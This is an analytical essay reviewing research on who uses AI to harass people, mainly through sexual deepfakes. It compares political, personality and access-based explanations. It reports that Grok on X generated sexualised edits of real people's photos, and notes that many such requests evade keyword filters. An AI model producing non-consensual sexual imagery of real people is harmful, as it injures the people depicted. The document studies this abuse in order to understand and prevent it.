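Psychologists have also compared how people on the left and right treat information that favours their opponents. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 American experiments, with 18,815 participants in total, that measured whether people judged the same information more favourably when it suited their politics.

In a classic experiment of this kind, supporters and opponents of the death penalty rated invented studies of whether it deters murder. People thought the research was better when they liked its conclusion, even though the methods were the same. Other experimenters kept a policy the same and changed which party supported it.

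| | Average bias (correlation) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 0.235 | 0.192 to 0.276 |
| Conservatives | 0.255 | 0.205 to 0.304 |
| Everyone | 0.245 | 0.208 to 0.280 |

A correlation of 0.245 is modest. If one person saw the agreeable version and another saw the disagreeable one, the first would give the higher rating about 64% of the time, compared with 50% with no bias. When Ditto and colleagues compared liberals with conservatives inside each study, the average difference was 0.009, not statistically significant.

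Individual results vary widely around the average. On gun control, for example, Kahan, Peters and colleagues found much more bias among conservatives, while one of MacCoun and Paletz's samples showed bias only among liberals. Ditto and colleagues calculated that the true difference in a future study could plausibly be as large as 0.175 in either direction. They tested several possible explanations for the variation, including the topic and the type of sample, but none was statistically significant.

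Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, replied that these experiments could not support a claim of equality. Most of the researchers had chosen their topics for other reasons, and Baron and Jost argued that those choices systematically avoided differences between left and right. They also said that the "bias" was not irrational, because someone with good reasons to believe that the death penalty doesn't deter murder should be suspicious of a study that says it does, just as a doctor should be suspicious of a thermometer that reads 45°C for a healthy patient. In their view, identifying bias requires some standard of accuracy, and other research suggests that good habits of reasoning are more common among American liberals.

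Ditto's team replied in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (Ditto, Clark and colleagues, 2019) that the experiments covered abortion, immigration, taxes, health care and many other central disputes, and that researchers who weren't comparing the two sides had little reason to bias the result. On rationality, they had left out experiments that measured only people's general opinions after reading something. The rest asked people to judge the information itself, such as the quality of a study or whether to approve a policy. They argued that prior beliefs may properly affect a conclusion, but that someone who judges every study by whether it agrees with their beliefs can never learn that those beliefs are wrong.

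They gave three examples in which they thought prior beliefs were a poor excuse. People were more likely to accept an unclear ballot mark as a vote if it was for their own candidate, thought a dirty campaign trick was worse when the other party used it, and were quicker to call protesters' behaviour intimidating if they opposed the cause. The first example is weak evidence, because the meta-analysis lists that study's effect as only 0.041, which was not statistically significant. The protest experiment is much better evidence, because participants watched the same video and the effect was 0.353 for liberals and 0.380 for conservatives.

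Ditto's team argues more convincingly about whether these experiments show bias, but Baron and Jost are right that 51 experiments on topics chosen for other purposes can't show that left and right are equally biased about politics in general. Ditto's team describes the equivalence as psychological rather than moral, and recommends studying when each side is biased instead of which side is worse.

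The protest experiment also matters for counting harassers. If viewers on both sides are quicker to see intimidation in people they oppose, the number of complaints against each side will depend partly on the viewers' politics. A platform where most users lean left could receive more reports about right-wing users even if both sides behaved identically, and the reverse could happen on one that leans right.

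### Do researchers' own politics affect their findings?

Everyone in this debate accepts that liberals greatly outnumber conservatives in social psychology. Duarte and colleagues argued in *Political Diversity Will Improve Social Psychological Science* (2015) that this imbalance harms the research. Liberal psychologists may be slow to notice when a question assumes a liberal answer, and may see little reason to study prejudice on their own side. Holbo (2017) discusses this argument in *Heterodoxy Contra Holbo*.

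Some evidence suggests that social psychology is biased against conservatives. Ditto's team cites an analysis of abstracts in the field that found more negative descriptions of conservatives than of liberals. Older experiments found that liberal psychologists rated a manuscript more highly when its results favoured a left-wing group, and that ethics boards were less likely to approve proposals to study discrimination against white men than against ethnic minorities. But a biased process doesn't always produce false results. Reinero and colleagues (2020) examined 194 psychology articles whose findings other researchers had tried to replicate, and found that liberal-leaning results were no less likely to replicate than conservative-leaning ones.

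That is reassuring about results that favour liberals, but a study can replicate and still have the item-content problem. If a racism scale includes a question about busing, conservatives will score higher in every replication.

A more direct test is to give researchers with different views the same data. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) examined an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams studied whether immigration affects public support for social programmes. The researchers first stated their views on immigration policy. Half wanted looser laws and fewer than one in ten wanted stricter ones, according to Borjas and Breznau's account in City Journal.

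The teams produced 1,253 statistical models, with results ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. In the working-paper version, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, Borjas and Breznau report that pro-immigration teams found more positive effects and anti-immigration teams found more negative ones. Other participants also rated the methods lower when the team had strong views on either side.

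In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl reproduced Borjas and Breznau's published figures but traced the link with ideology to a coding error. The error had in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the ideological pattern. After Auspurg and Brüderl corrected it, the link was not robust. In the newsletter *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a commentator accepts that such bias may exist but concludes that Borjas and Breznau did not document it.

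There is stronger evidence that researchers' politics influences what they study and how they describe it than that it changes their results. The direction of any bias is also uncertain. Baron and Jost doubt that psychology necessarily has a liberal bias and worry about pressure to treat the two sides as equal when they aren't. Ditto's team agrees that a preference for finding equality would be just as damaging.

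### From equal hostility to harassment

None of these studies measured harassment, with or without AI. Even if left and right were equally hostile, one side could harass more, because few hostile people become harassers and the proportion who do might differ. Suppose each side has 100,000 people, 10,000 of whom strongly dislike their opponents. If 1% of the hostile people on one side and 3% on the other use AI to harass someone, the first side will have 100 harassers and the second 300, even though a survey of attitudes would find no difference between them.

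In Costello and colleagues' survey of 834 Americans, people high in left-wing authoritarianism were somewhat more likely to block, hide or unfriend others over politics (r = 0.24), while people high in right-wing authoritarianism were slightly less likely to (r = −0.13). Blocking someone is a sign of intolerance, but it is also a way to avoid them, and it isn't harassment.

*False Equivalencies: Online Activism from Left to Right* argues that left-wing activists rely mainly on hashtag campaigns and offline protest, while right-wing activists manipulate established media, move to alternative platforms and work with partisan outlets. These differences might affect who adopts image generators and how they use them. The two sides could therefore dislike each other equally, even though Chang and colleagues found that Republican-leaning Instagram users more often used AI images to attack the other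 side.

Equal hostility would still be a reason to reject the common practice of testing a generator only with requests to degrade migrants, Muslims and feminists. Someone who does this will mostly find abuse that appeals to the right, and may conclude that the right is the problem. Tests with evangelical Christians, police officers and conservative politicians as targets would show whether the generator produces abuse that appeals to the left as readily, but not how many people on either side ask for it.

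The ideological-conflict hypothesis also does little to explain harassment that isn't political. A clash of worldviews doesn't explain why James Strahler harassed his former partners, and knowing which groups he disliked would probably not have helped anyone predict it.

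## The view that personality and attitudes predict better than politics

Cases like James Strahler's are a natural starting point for this view because they don't seem to depend on how the offender votes. Its supporters expect harassers to be callous, to enjoy other people's distress, or to believe that a fake picture hurts nobody. They also expect to find such people in every party, so they think a survey only about politics would miss most of what predicts harassment.

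### The Dark Tetrad

The Dark Tetrad is a group of four personality traits that psychologists measure together. *The influence of dark personality and pornography on sexual aggression beliefs* describes narcissism as grandiosity and a need for approval, Machiavellianism as a tendency to manipulate and use other people, and psychopathy as impulsiveness with little empathy or morality. People high in everyday sadism enjoy causing suffering or watching it. Everyone gets a score on each trait, and the scores are not diagnoses. *Dark Traits, Harassment and Rape Myths Acceptances Among University Students* notes that the traits are not necessarily pathological.

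Psychologists first grouped narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy as the "Dark Triad" and added sadism later, so they often combine two questionnaires to measure all four traits. In *The Dark Tetrad*, Gómez-Leal, Fernández-Berrocal and colleagues (2024) gave 1,149 people the Short Dark Triad and a separate sadism scale. They found one group that stood out mainly for narcissism and another for Machiavellianism, which suggests that the traits don't always occur together. But according to *The Moderating Effects of “Dark” Personality Traits and Message Vividness*, some psychologists think the Dark Triad traits are practically interchangeable in the general population.

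### Psychopathy and willingness to make sexual deepfakes

Fido, Rao and Harper carried out two surveys in Britain for *Celebrity status, sex, and variation in psychopathy predicts judgements*. In the first, 290 adults completed a 29-item psychopathy questionnaire and read a story about someone who makes a fake pornographic video and shows it to friends. They then imagined being attracted to a person in their social circle who didn't want a sexual relationship with them. They were to imagine that free software could put that person's face into a pornographic film, with "absolutely no chance" of getting caught. They rated how likely they would be to make the film, and to share it, from 0% to 100%.

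In the researchers' statistical model, the typical person put their chances at about 12% for making a film and 2% for sharing one. The table shows how strongly each part of the psychopathy scale correlated with these estimates.

| Part of the scale | Sample statement | Making | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | "I purposely flatter people to get them on my side" | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Affective | "People sometimes say that I'm cold hearted" | 0.34 | 0.26 |
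| Lifestyle | "I rarely follow the rules" | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Antisocial | "I have tricked someone into giving me money" | 0.27 | 0.42 |

The four parts of psychopathy overlap, so Fido and colleagues also tested them together, along with each person's sex, the details of the story and belief that the world is fair. Of the four parts, only the interpersonal one still predicted willingness to make a deepfake, while the interpersonal and antisocial parts both predicted willingness to share one. The full model explained 28% of the variation in willingness to make deepfakes and 22% for sharing. Psychopathy doesn't account for all of that. Men put their chance of making a deepfake about 12 percentage points higher than women did, though the sexes hardly differed on sharing.

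In the second survey, 364 people each responded to six scenarios, in which the victim was a celebrity, a friend or a stranger and the video was for private use or for sharing. This time only the antisocial part of the scale predicted willingness, and all the predictors together explained just 10% of the variation.

However, each person tended to give similar answers across all six scenarios. When the model also accounted for each person's general willingness, it explained 54% of the variation. This supports the idea that some people are consistently more willing than others, but psychopathy, sex and age accounted for little of the difference between them.

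The answers were also very uneven. People attracted to women gave an average of about 13% for a private video of a celebrity, with a standard deviation of 24 points, so many must have answered near zero while a few gave high figures. A few people answering as a joke could therefore affect the results. Some of the correlation may also reflect candour, since a person who admits to tricking others out of money is probably more willing to admit an interest in making deepfakes.

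### Attitudes that excuse harm

Marns and Hollett (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Exploring a potential link between personality traits, sexual assault attitudes*. They surveyed 213 heterosexual men from an Australian university and the surrounding community, and asked how likely the men would be to create sexual deepfakes in hypothetical situations. They also measured the men's Dark Tetrad personality traits and their rape myth acceptance, which is agreement with false beliefs that blame victims of sexual violence or play down what happened to them.

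Men who minimised or excused harm were more willing to make deepfakes, but blaming victims did not predict willingness. The dark traits had small positive correlations with willingness, but Marns and Hollett report that these were no longer significant after controlling for age and education.

In Edith Cowan University's *Attitudes, not personality, may drive deepfake pornography creation*, Hollett called the result promising because attitudes are easier to change than personality. That is true if the attitudes come before the desire to make a deepfake. But a man who already wants to make one may adopt the attitudes afterwards as an excuse, and a survey taken at one time can't show which came first. In the interviews described by Monash Lens' *Inside the minds of deepfake abusers*, perpetrators did play down their actions to justify themselves.

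The attitudes are also close to the conduct they are supposed to predict. According to the university, the survey asked about beliefs that excuse sharing or requesting intimate images within people's own networks. Unsurprisingly, a man who sees little wrong with that is also more willing to make a fake. *The Development and Validation of the Deepfake Myth Acceptance Scale (DMAS)* describes a questionnaire that comes closer still, with six items about false beliefs, such as that fake videos do no harm because they are fake. A scale like this may predict well but explain little, because it doesn't measure why some men hold the belief.

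### Why the two studies may differ

The studies disagree about personality, but they agree more about attitudes than their conclusions suggest. In the first British survey, people who thought the victim suffered less harm were more willing to make a deepfake (r = −0.28). Blaming the victim was more weakly linked to willingness (r = 0.14). Marns and Hollett likewise found that excusing harm mattered and blaming victims did not.

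The inclusion of women in the British surveys explains only a small part of the correlation between psychopathy and willingness. Women score lower on both, so including them makes the two look more closely related than they are among men alone. But when the published correlations are adjusted for sex, the one between interpersonal psychopathy and making deepfakes falls only from 0.45 to about 0.41.

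The Australian sample was small enough to miss a weak effect. If the true correlation were 0.1, a survey of 213 people would produce a statistically significant result only about three times in ten. But it would almost always detect a correlation of 0.4, so sample size can't be the whole explanation either.

Differences in measurement are more likely to matter. Fido and colleagues used a long questionnaire about psychopathy alone, with separate scores for its four parts. Marns and Hollett tested four overlapping traits together, so the estimated effect of each trait reflects only what it doesn't share with the others. Including attitudes could reduce these effects further if callous men are more likely to make excuses. Still, the correlations in the Australian survey were small before any of these adjustments.

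The promise that nobody would be caught may also have made psychopathy look more important in Britain. If callous people hold back mainly because they fear punishment, a scenario that removes this fear will make them differ more from other people than they do in ordinary life.

### Image abuse that people admit to

Some researchers have asked about past conduct instead. For *Personality, Attitudinal, and Demographic Predictors of Non-consensual Dissemination of Intimate Images*, Karasavva and Forth (2022) surveyed 810 undergraduates, 13.7% of whom said they had shared someone's nude or sexual pictures without consent. *The Relationship between Dark Triad Personality Traits and Sexting Behaviors* covered 6,093 young people in 11 countries and combined non-consensual sexting and sexting under pressure in one measure.

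| Study | What people reported | Dark traits that predicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Fido and colleagues, first survey | Willingness to make a deepfake | Psychopathy (interpersonal part) |
| Fido and colleagues, second survey | Willingness to make a deepfake, for private use or to share | Psychopathy (antisocial part) |
| Marns and Hollett | Willingness to make a deepfake | None |
| Karasavva and Forth | Having shared real images without consent | Narcissism and sadism |
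| *The Relationship between Dark Triad Personality Traits and Sexting Behaviors* | Non-consensual or pressured sexting | Machiavellianism and psychopathy |

Some variation is expected because the studies did not all measure the same traits. Even so, the table supports a claim about any particular trait much less well than the vague claim that unpleasant people are more likely to abuse images. Karasavva and Forth also found a predictor based on experience rather than personality: people whose own images had been distributed were more likely to have distributed someone else's.

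None of these people needed generative AI. Forwarding an intimate image that a partner once sent is a different act from making a fake one of a classmate, and it requires access to a real image. Researchers have barely begun to test whether dark traits predict actual harassment with AI.

### Status-seeking and political hostility

Research on political arguments is especially useful here because it measures personality and party in the same people. In *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility*, Bor and Petersen (2021) investigated why political discussion seems nastier online. In eight studies with 8,434 participants in the United States and Denmark, they found little support for the popular explanation that people lose their restraint when they can't see who they are talking to.

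In four of their surveys, Bor and Petersen asked people how often they had been hostile in political discussions online and face to face, in most cases over the past 30 days. The questions covered offensive comments, threats and harassment. The correlation between online and offline hostility ranged from 0.80 to 0.89. Asking such similar questions side by side may account for part of that, but a correlation this high is hard to reconcile with the idea that the internet makes otherwise gentle people hostile. Bor and Petersen argue that online hostility is simply easier for others to see.

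People who were hostile online tended to be willing to take large risks for status. The questionnaire for this trait includes a statement about enjoying fame and power despite a high risk of assassination. In three surveys, the trait's correlation with online hostility was between 0.41 and 0.53.

Party identification hardly predicted online hostility. In the first American survey, hostility averaged 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. A person one standard deviation above average in status-seeking scored about 0.06 higher, after allowing for age, sex, income and other factors, while the coefficient for party identification was 0.003. In Denmark, Bor and Petersen found almost no difference between supporters of the left-wing and right-wing blocs, though people outside both blocs were slightly more hostile online.

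This is the best evidence for the view, but it has important gaps. A measure that runs from one party to the other can't detect whether committed partisans on both sides are more hostile than moderates. It also doesn't record whom people attack. Politics may predict that well, even if it is a weak predictor of how often they attack.

Bor, Marie and colleagues later surveyed social media users in 30 countries for *Social media users experience more political hostility* and found more hostility in less democratic and less economically equal societies.

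### The need for chaos

Some people who spread hostile material seem to dislike the whole political system. Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023), in *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, call this outlook the need for chaos, a wish to destroy the existing order and gain status in what follows. They measured it with seven statements, including "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things". Most people disagreed with the statements, and the average score in the first survey was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

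Eight American surveys with a total of 10,921 participants measured willingness to share damaging rumours about politicians, such as a claim that Barack Obama was running a "shadow government" against Donald Trump. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on the need for chaos were about 10 percentage points more willing to share the rumours, although the difference ranged from 4 to 19 points between surveys.

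Democrats and Republicans were each more willing to believe and share rumours about the other party. People high in the need for chaos were willing to share rumours about both parties, including their own. Averaged over belief and sharing, party and the need for chaos were about equally strong influences, but party influenced what people believed more than what they were willing to share.

Petersen and colleagues also asked why people would share a rumour. Among those who scored lowest on the need for chaos, Democrats' and Republicans' motives differed by about 35 percentage points, because each side wanted to damage the other. The gap disappeared among those who scored highest. They wanted to mobilise people against both parties, and in another survey they were also motivated partly by amusing their friends.

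A later study, covered in PsyPost's *The need for chaos is linked to the sharing of conspiracy theories* (2023), found no robust link between party or ideology and willingness to share conspiracy theories, even ones that suited a person's own side. The evidence on party is therefore mixed, and the need for chaos is the more consistent predictor.

The need for chaos can change with a person's circumstances. Petersen and colleagues found it mainly in people who want status and feel lonely or low in the social order, so it could rise after someone loses a job and fall again later. Their surveys measured intentions to share existing rumours about politicians. Someone who would do that might also enjoy making a humiliating fake of a neighbour, but the surveys didn't cover that.

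### Does personality really predict better than politics?

Neither Fido and colleagues nor Marns and Hollett included politics among their predictors, so their studies can show that psychopathy or excuses are related to willingness to make sexual deepfakes, but not that either predicts it better than ideology does. Research on hostility does compare personality with ideology. Personality is clearly the better predictor for arguments about politics, and the two predict about equally well for rumours.

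It would also be unfair to compare the 28% of variation that Fido and colleagues explained with the much smaller figures for politics and harassment, because the 28% is for what people imagine doing. Gutierrez and Leaper found that hostile sexism was only about half as strongly correlated with behaviour as with attitudes. If the link between psychopathy and deepfakes shrank in the same proportion, it would fall from 0.45 to 0.22 and explain about 5% of the variation.

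Earlier research on terrorism is another reason for caution. Psychologists tried to link dark personality traits directly to terrorism, but other researchers largely dismissed that work as unsound, according to *The Moderating Effects of “Dark” Personality Traits and Message Vividness*.

Even a strong relationship between personality and harassment would be of little use for identifying offenders. Suppose that 1% of a service's users harass someone, and that users in the top tenth for psychopathy are five times as likely to do so as everyone else. About 3.6% of that top tenth would be harassers. If the company banned everyone in the top tenth, about 96% of the people it banned would not be harassers, and it would still miss 64% of those who were.

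No company could carry out the ban anyway, because it doesn't know its users' scores. If it made them complete a questionnaire, the manipulative ones would presumably lie. A company could try to infer personality from what people type, but real prompts may reveal less than those in *The Company You Keep* (2026). The study tested how language models respond to 192 prompts written to express dark traits. Each prompt described some bad behaviour, justified it and asked for approval, with a question such as "That's normal, right?" The researchers knew which trait lay behind each prompt because they had designed it to express that trait. A real user who wants a fake nude of a colleague doesn't need to explain himself, and his request is much better evidence of his intent than a guess about his character.

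Attitudes can't be seen either, but a company or a school can address them without knowing who holds them, for example by warning everyone about the harm that fake images do. The Australian survey couldn't show whether such a warning would reduce abuse.

### How attitudes could bring politics back in

Rape myth acceptance may be related to ideology. If it is, such attitudes could be one of the ways politics matters, rather than an alternative to it. In a statistical model that included both, attitudes would tend to appear to be the stronger predictor because they are more directly related to the act.

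The evidence for this view is mostly indirect. Hostile sexism correlates at 0.47 with attitudes that excuse abuse. If social dominance orientation (SDO) correlates at 0.5 with hostile sexism, as in the earlier example, then hostile sexism alone would produce a correlation of about 0.24 between SDO and those attitudes. That would be large enough to matter to a researcher, but it would leave about 94% of the variation in the attitudes unexplained, and their link with voting would probably be weaker still.

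In the Australian survey, excusing harm predicted willingness to make deepfakes, but blaming victims did not. A link between ideology and rape myths in general might come mainly from the questions about blame, so it might not apply to deepfakes. The belief that a picture is harmless because it is fake has no obvious connection to the left or the right. Researchers could look for one by asking the same people about their politics, their personality, what they think of deepfakes and what they have done. If people on the right excused the harm more often, that would be a plausible explanation for any higher rate of abuse among them. If they didn't, the case for linking right-wing politics to sexual deepfakes would be considerably weaker.

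## The view that access and circumstance decide

Personality and political opinions change slowly, but AI-enabled harassment can increase sharply within weeks of a new tool's release. Some people conclude that the tool matters more than the user. They think many people will humiliate a colleague if they already have her photograph, need to type only one sentence, and expect their friends to laugh.

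Criminologists call the general version of this idea routine activity theory. Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed it in 1979, and Döring and Le (2026) apply it to sexual deepfakes. It holds that a crime happens only when a willing offender meets a suitable target and nobody is in a position to stop it. Crime can therefore rise even if the number of willing offenders stays the same. Generators make targets easier to find, because any photograph will do, and they leave other people little chance to intervene, because making a deepfake can take a minute on a private phone.

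### How the effort fell

Ding and colleagues trace the first sexual deepfakes to December 2017, when Reddit users put the faces of famous women onto pornographic performers. The early software took skill to use and often gave poor results. DeepNude, a 2019 app that "undressed" people in photographs, needed no such skill and had more than 95,000 active users. It worked only on women because its developers had trained it only on pictures of women, so the tool's design limited who could become a victim.

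Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) note in *From Celebrities to Anyone* that customising an image model to depict a particular person used to take about 20 clear pictures, which made celebrities the easiest targets. Newer tools need only one, so a former partner or a classmate is now as easy to fake as a film star. Some services charge as little as six cents an image.

### Grok on X

Grok removed most of the remaining effort because it works inside a social network. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes four steps that people previously had to take to publish a sexual deepfake: find a capable tool, obtain a picture of the victim, generate the fake in private, and post it somewhere else. On X, a user can reply to a woman's own photograph and ask Grok to change her clothes. The result appears in the same thread, where she and her followers can see it, so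 generating the fake also publishes it.

Elon Musk's company xAI built Grok into X in December 2024 but did not add image editing until December 2025. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of 3 million sexualised images in 11 days comes from the following weeks. On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. Five days later, it announced technical restrictions that were supposed to stop people from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The European Commission also opened a formal investigation.

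This is the best evidence that access matters. A change in the tool explains the surge better than a change in X's users, who can't have become much more callous or right-wing in a few weeks. The tool's results were also public, so each fake showed other users that the request worked and that people were getting away with it.

Fontana and colleagues studied what happened after the restrictions. They collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and examined 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. They looked for cases where a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had produced it. An AI model that interprets both pictures and text found 2,643 likely cases. One of the researchers checked them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations examined. In 57 of these, the user claimed to be the person in the picture,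 and excluding them lowers the figure to 2.94%.

Most of the requests were for changes to an existing picture. About 60% were for more revealing clothing, 42% for the removal of clothes or more nudity, and 20% for a different pose or angle. Three-quarters of the conversations combined at least two kinds of change. Many of the instructions would look harmless without the photograph, so a filter that searches for explicit words would miss them.

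The restrictions didn't end the abuse. They may have reduced it, but Fontana and colleagues couldn't tell because they had no comparable data from before January.

Of 19,998 users who asked Grok for an image, 839 (4.2%) had at least one confirmed case of abuse. Most of the 839 had only one, but 170 repeat users accounted for 56% of all cases, and the nine most active accounted for 20%. The study did not measure the users' age, sex or politics, so it can't show whether any political group was overrepresented.

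The 4.2% figure probably underestimates how many of these users ever tried, because it leaves out requests that Grok refused, private conversations, and public ones that the researchers didn't collect. It also can't be applied to everyone with access to a generator, because these users were unusual: they used X and, under the January rules, had to pay to make images.

About 81% of the people depicted looked female, and 86% of the conversations targeted only one person. The AI model classed 23% of the victims as private individuals and 5% as politicians, although its guesses about people's public roles were right only about half the time. Most of the requests therefore had no obvious political purpose, whatever the users' own opinions were.

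### What people admit to

In *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse*, Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2026) asked 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States whether they had made, shared or threatened to share sexual deepfakes. Overall, 3.2% said they had, and 18% said they had deliberately viewed such material.

*Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) reports rates of 6.1% in the UK, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the US. The overall rate is 3.2%, although each country supplied about 2,400 people and the simple average of the three rates is 4.1%. The researchers probably weighted the countries by population, since the US has more than three-quarters of the adults in the three countries and weighting the rates by approximate adult populations gives 3.2%. The overall figure therefore mostly reflects the US rate, and 6.1% is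 the better figure for planning safeguards in the UK.

Men, younger adults, non-white respondents and people with a disability were more likely to admit to this abuse. Less educated people also seemed more likely to, but that difference disappeared when Umbach and colleagues adjusted for other demographic factors. In the UK, the adjustment also removed the difference between white and non-white respondents. Hedrih reports no political predictors.

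The effect of age fits the idea that access matters, since young people probably use generators more and have more friends who do. The effect of sex fits less well. Women can open the same apps and have photographs of as many people, yet men were more likely to commit the abuse, and 29% of men had deliberately viewed sexual deepfakes, compared with 8% of women. Access also doesn't readily explain why the British rate was more than twice the American one, because people in both countries can use much the same tools.

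The motives were often casual. People who made sexual deepfakes most often said they were experimenting with the technology or showing off, and those who shared them most often said they did it for fun or as a joke. This fits the view that easy tools draw in people with no grudge against the victim. But 22% of makers and 26% of sharers said they wanted to destroy the victim's reputation, and 12% of makers and 20% of sharers said they did it for money.

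Current or former sexual partners were the most frequent targets, which supports the idea that people abuse whoever they can easily reach. Jealousy or revenge, which often motiv
ates harassment without AI, could also explain this pattern. Partners are easy targets, but offenders also have strong feelings about them, so the survey can't separate the two explanations.

More people reported sharing sexual deepfakes of men (56%) than of women (41%), which seems to conflict with the finding that victims on X were mostly women. One possible explanation is that a few people who target women make a great many images, while a survey counts each person once. Survey error may also contribute.

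Earlier surveys don't show whether the abuse has become more common. In the ten-country survey that Bengio and colleagues cite, carried out in 2023, 1.8% admitted to some involvement. The later 3.2% doesn't necessarily mean a rise, because the UK was not among the ten countries, and the earlier questions concentrated on face-swapped pornography and went only to people who had some idea what it was. The figure was higher in an even older survey, with results published in 2022, in which about 8% of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the UK admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share a digitally altered sexual image of someone. That question covered ordinary photo editing as well as AI, so a fair number of people were willing to do this when it took more work.

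### Tolerant friends and helpful strangers

Ease of use doesn't explain why someone would want to show a fake to other people. For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 victims and 10 offenders in Australia in June 2024. One explanation they explored was male peer support, the idea that some men abuse women partly because their friends approve. Friends can give advice on how to do it, pressure a man to fit in, or make him feel that such behaviour is normal.

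Flynn and colleagues conclude that criminal law isn't enough, and recommend that countries cooperate to regulate the availability of deepfake tools, searches for them and their advertising. That is reasonable given how easy the tools are to find. But a sample of ten offenders, recruited from a research company's database, can't show how many men with the same apps and similar friends don't offend.

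Offenders' explanations also call for caution because they may be excuses. Flynn and colleagues also used a much older theory about how people excuse their own wrongdoing, and one excuse it lists is blaming forces outside one's control. "The app made it easy" and "everyone was doing it" are excuses of this kind, and they match the explanation this view proposes. They could be true, but an offender has a motive to offer them either way.

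Schools are probably where an easy tool, a nearby target and an audience most often come together. Pupils see each other every day, can find photographs of almost any classmate, and share friends who know the victim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that schools have reported pupils using "nudify" apps to make and share sexual images of mostly female classmates. It also describes a study in which 17 American educators expressed growing concern. Such reports show that the problem exists but not how many pupils are involved. The survey by Umbach and colleagues can't supply that number because they asked adults only about what they had done since turning 18.

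People can also find tolerant company online. The message board 4chan has an Adult Requests section where people post photographs and ask others to turn them into sexual deepfakes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) read the opening posts of 1,000 threads there for *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* and found that 86% were requests for sexual deepfakes. Users often described the victims as girlfriends, wives, co-workers or classmates.

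Cui and colleagues studied the same section for 41 days from late January 2026. They found 16,876 requests, about three-quarters of them for fakes of people who weren't celebrities, and could match answers to only 23% of the requests. Non-celebrities also made up 56% of the victims in the 24,105 fakes the researchers identified. The researchers contrast this with 5% in earlier research, but the best-known site in that research allowed only fakes of celebrities, so its rules explain part of the difference.

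Cui and colleagues identified 61 active providers, meaning users with a distinct name who had each posted at least five fakes. Together they posted 21% of all the fakes, and one of them posted 780. The providers seemed to want recognition from other users, and some advertised paid work on Discord or Telegram. Seventeen also taught others how to make fakes.

Providers influenced what people asked for. Some offered a menu of sexual scenes, and some accepted only pictures of people the requester knew in real life. One said that requesters who gave the woman's name and their relationship to her were more likely to be chosen. Requests peaked when the most productive provider opened new threads, which suggests that offers of help prompt requests. But some requesters may have been waiting for a provider and would have asked anyway, so the peaks don't show how many requests the provider caused.

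The 4chan study provides no reliable evidence about the politics of either group, because about 91% of posts in the section were anonymous. The people who ask for fakes of their co-workers may not be the same people who post on 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for extreme views.

### What happened when Congress passed a law

If circumstances decide how much abuse there is, a new law or the closure of a large site should reduce it. The US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025, and a week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down after losing a service provider.

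Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro followed three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025: 4chan and two large pornographic sites that they chose not to name. They used synthetic control. For each section that carried sexual deepfakes, they combined other pornographic sections of the same site into a mixture whose activity had closely matched that section's before the law. They then used the mixture's later activity to estimate what would have happened without the law or the shutdown.

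| Section | Average weekly posts compared with the estimate |
|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | 737 more |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | 103 more |
| Website B, "Fakes" | 17 more (not significant) |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | 65 fewer (not significant) |
| 4chan, Adult Requests | 3,294 more |

Activity clearly didn't fall overall, but the cause of the increases is less certain. On Website A, the rise began in March, before the House vote. 4chan was offline for most of the second half of April, which makes the weeks around the vote hard to interpret. 4chan's result was the most extreme of ten boards, but any given board would rank first by chance 10% of the time.

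The two events came too close together to separate their effects. Some users of MrDeepfakes presumably moved to the other forums, which could have hidden any deterrent effect of the law. The law also had little force during the study. James Strahler, apparently the first person convicted under it, did not plead guilty until April 2026, and platforms had until May 2026 to set up a way for victims to request removal. Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms that month for *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* and found that all but one had some way to report such images by the deadline. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had found no sign of removals on the forums they studied. Their results show that passing a law was not enough, but they do not show that enforcing one would fail.

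A little evidence supports the other side. EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, reports that explicit bans on sexual deepfakes in EU countries appear to have a mild deterrent effect.

Supporters of the access view can easily explain the forum results, because the generators still worked and other forums were still open, so access had hardly changed. But the results also suggest that some users were determined, since they moved to another forum when theirs closed. Someone who made fakes only because a site was convenient might have stopped.

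### What access leaves unexplained

The main problem with this view is that most people with access don't offend. About 97% of the adults in the three-country survey said they had never made, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake. On X, 96% of the users who asked Grok for images had no confirmed case, although they could have made one with a single reply. Almost everyone has photographs of a colleague, a former partner or a neighbour. Because nearly everybody has both the tool and a potential target, having them can't explain why a particular person offends.

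Access also doesn't explain why a few people do so much. The nine most active users on X had the same tool as the rest. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports a similar pattern on Civitai, where users can offer payment for AI models and images. One-fifth of requesters made about half of the requests, and requests for deepfakes, not all of them sexual, were more concentrated than other kinds. Some of this may reflect spare time or money, but persistent users probably also want the images more.

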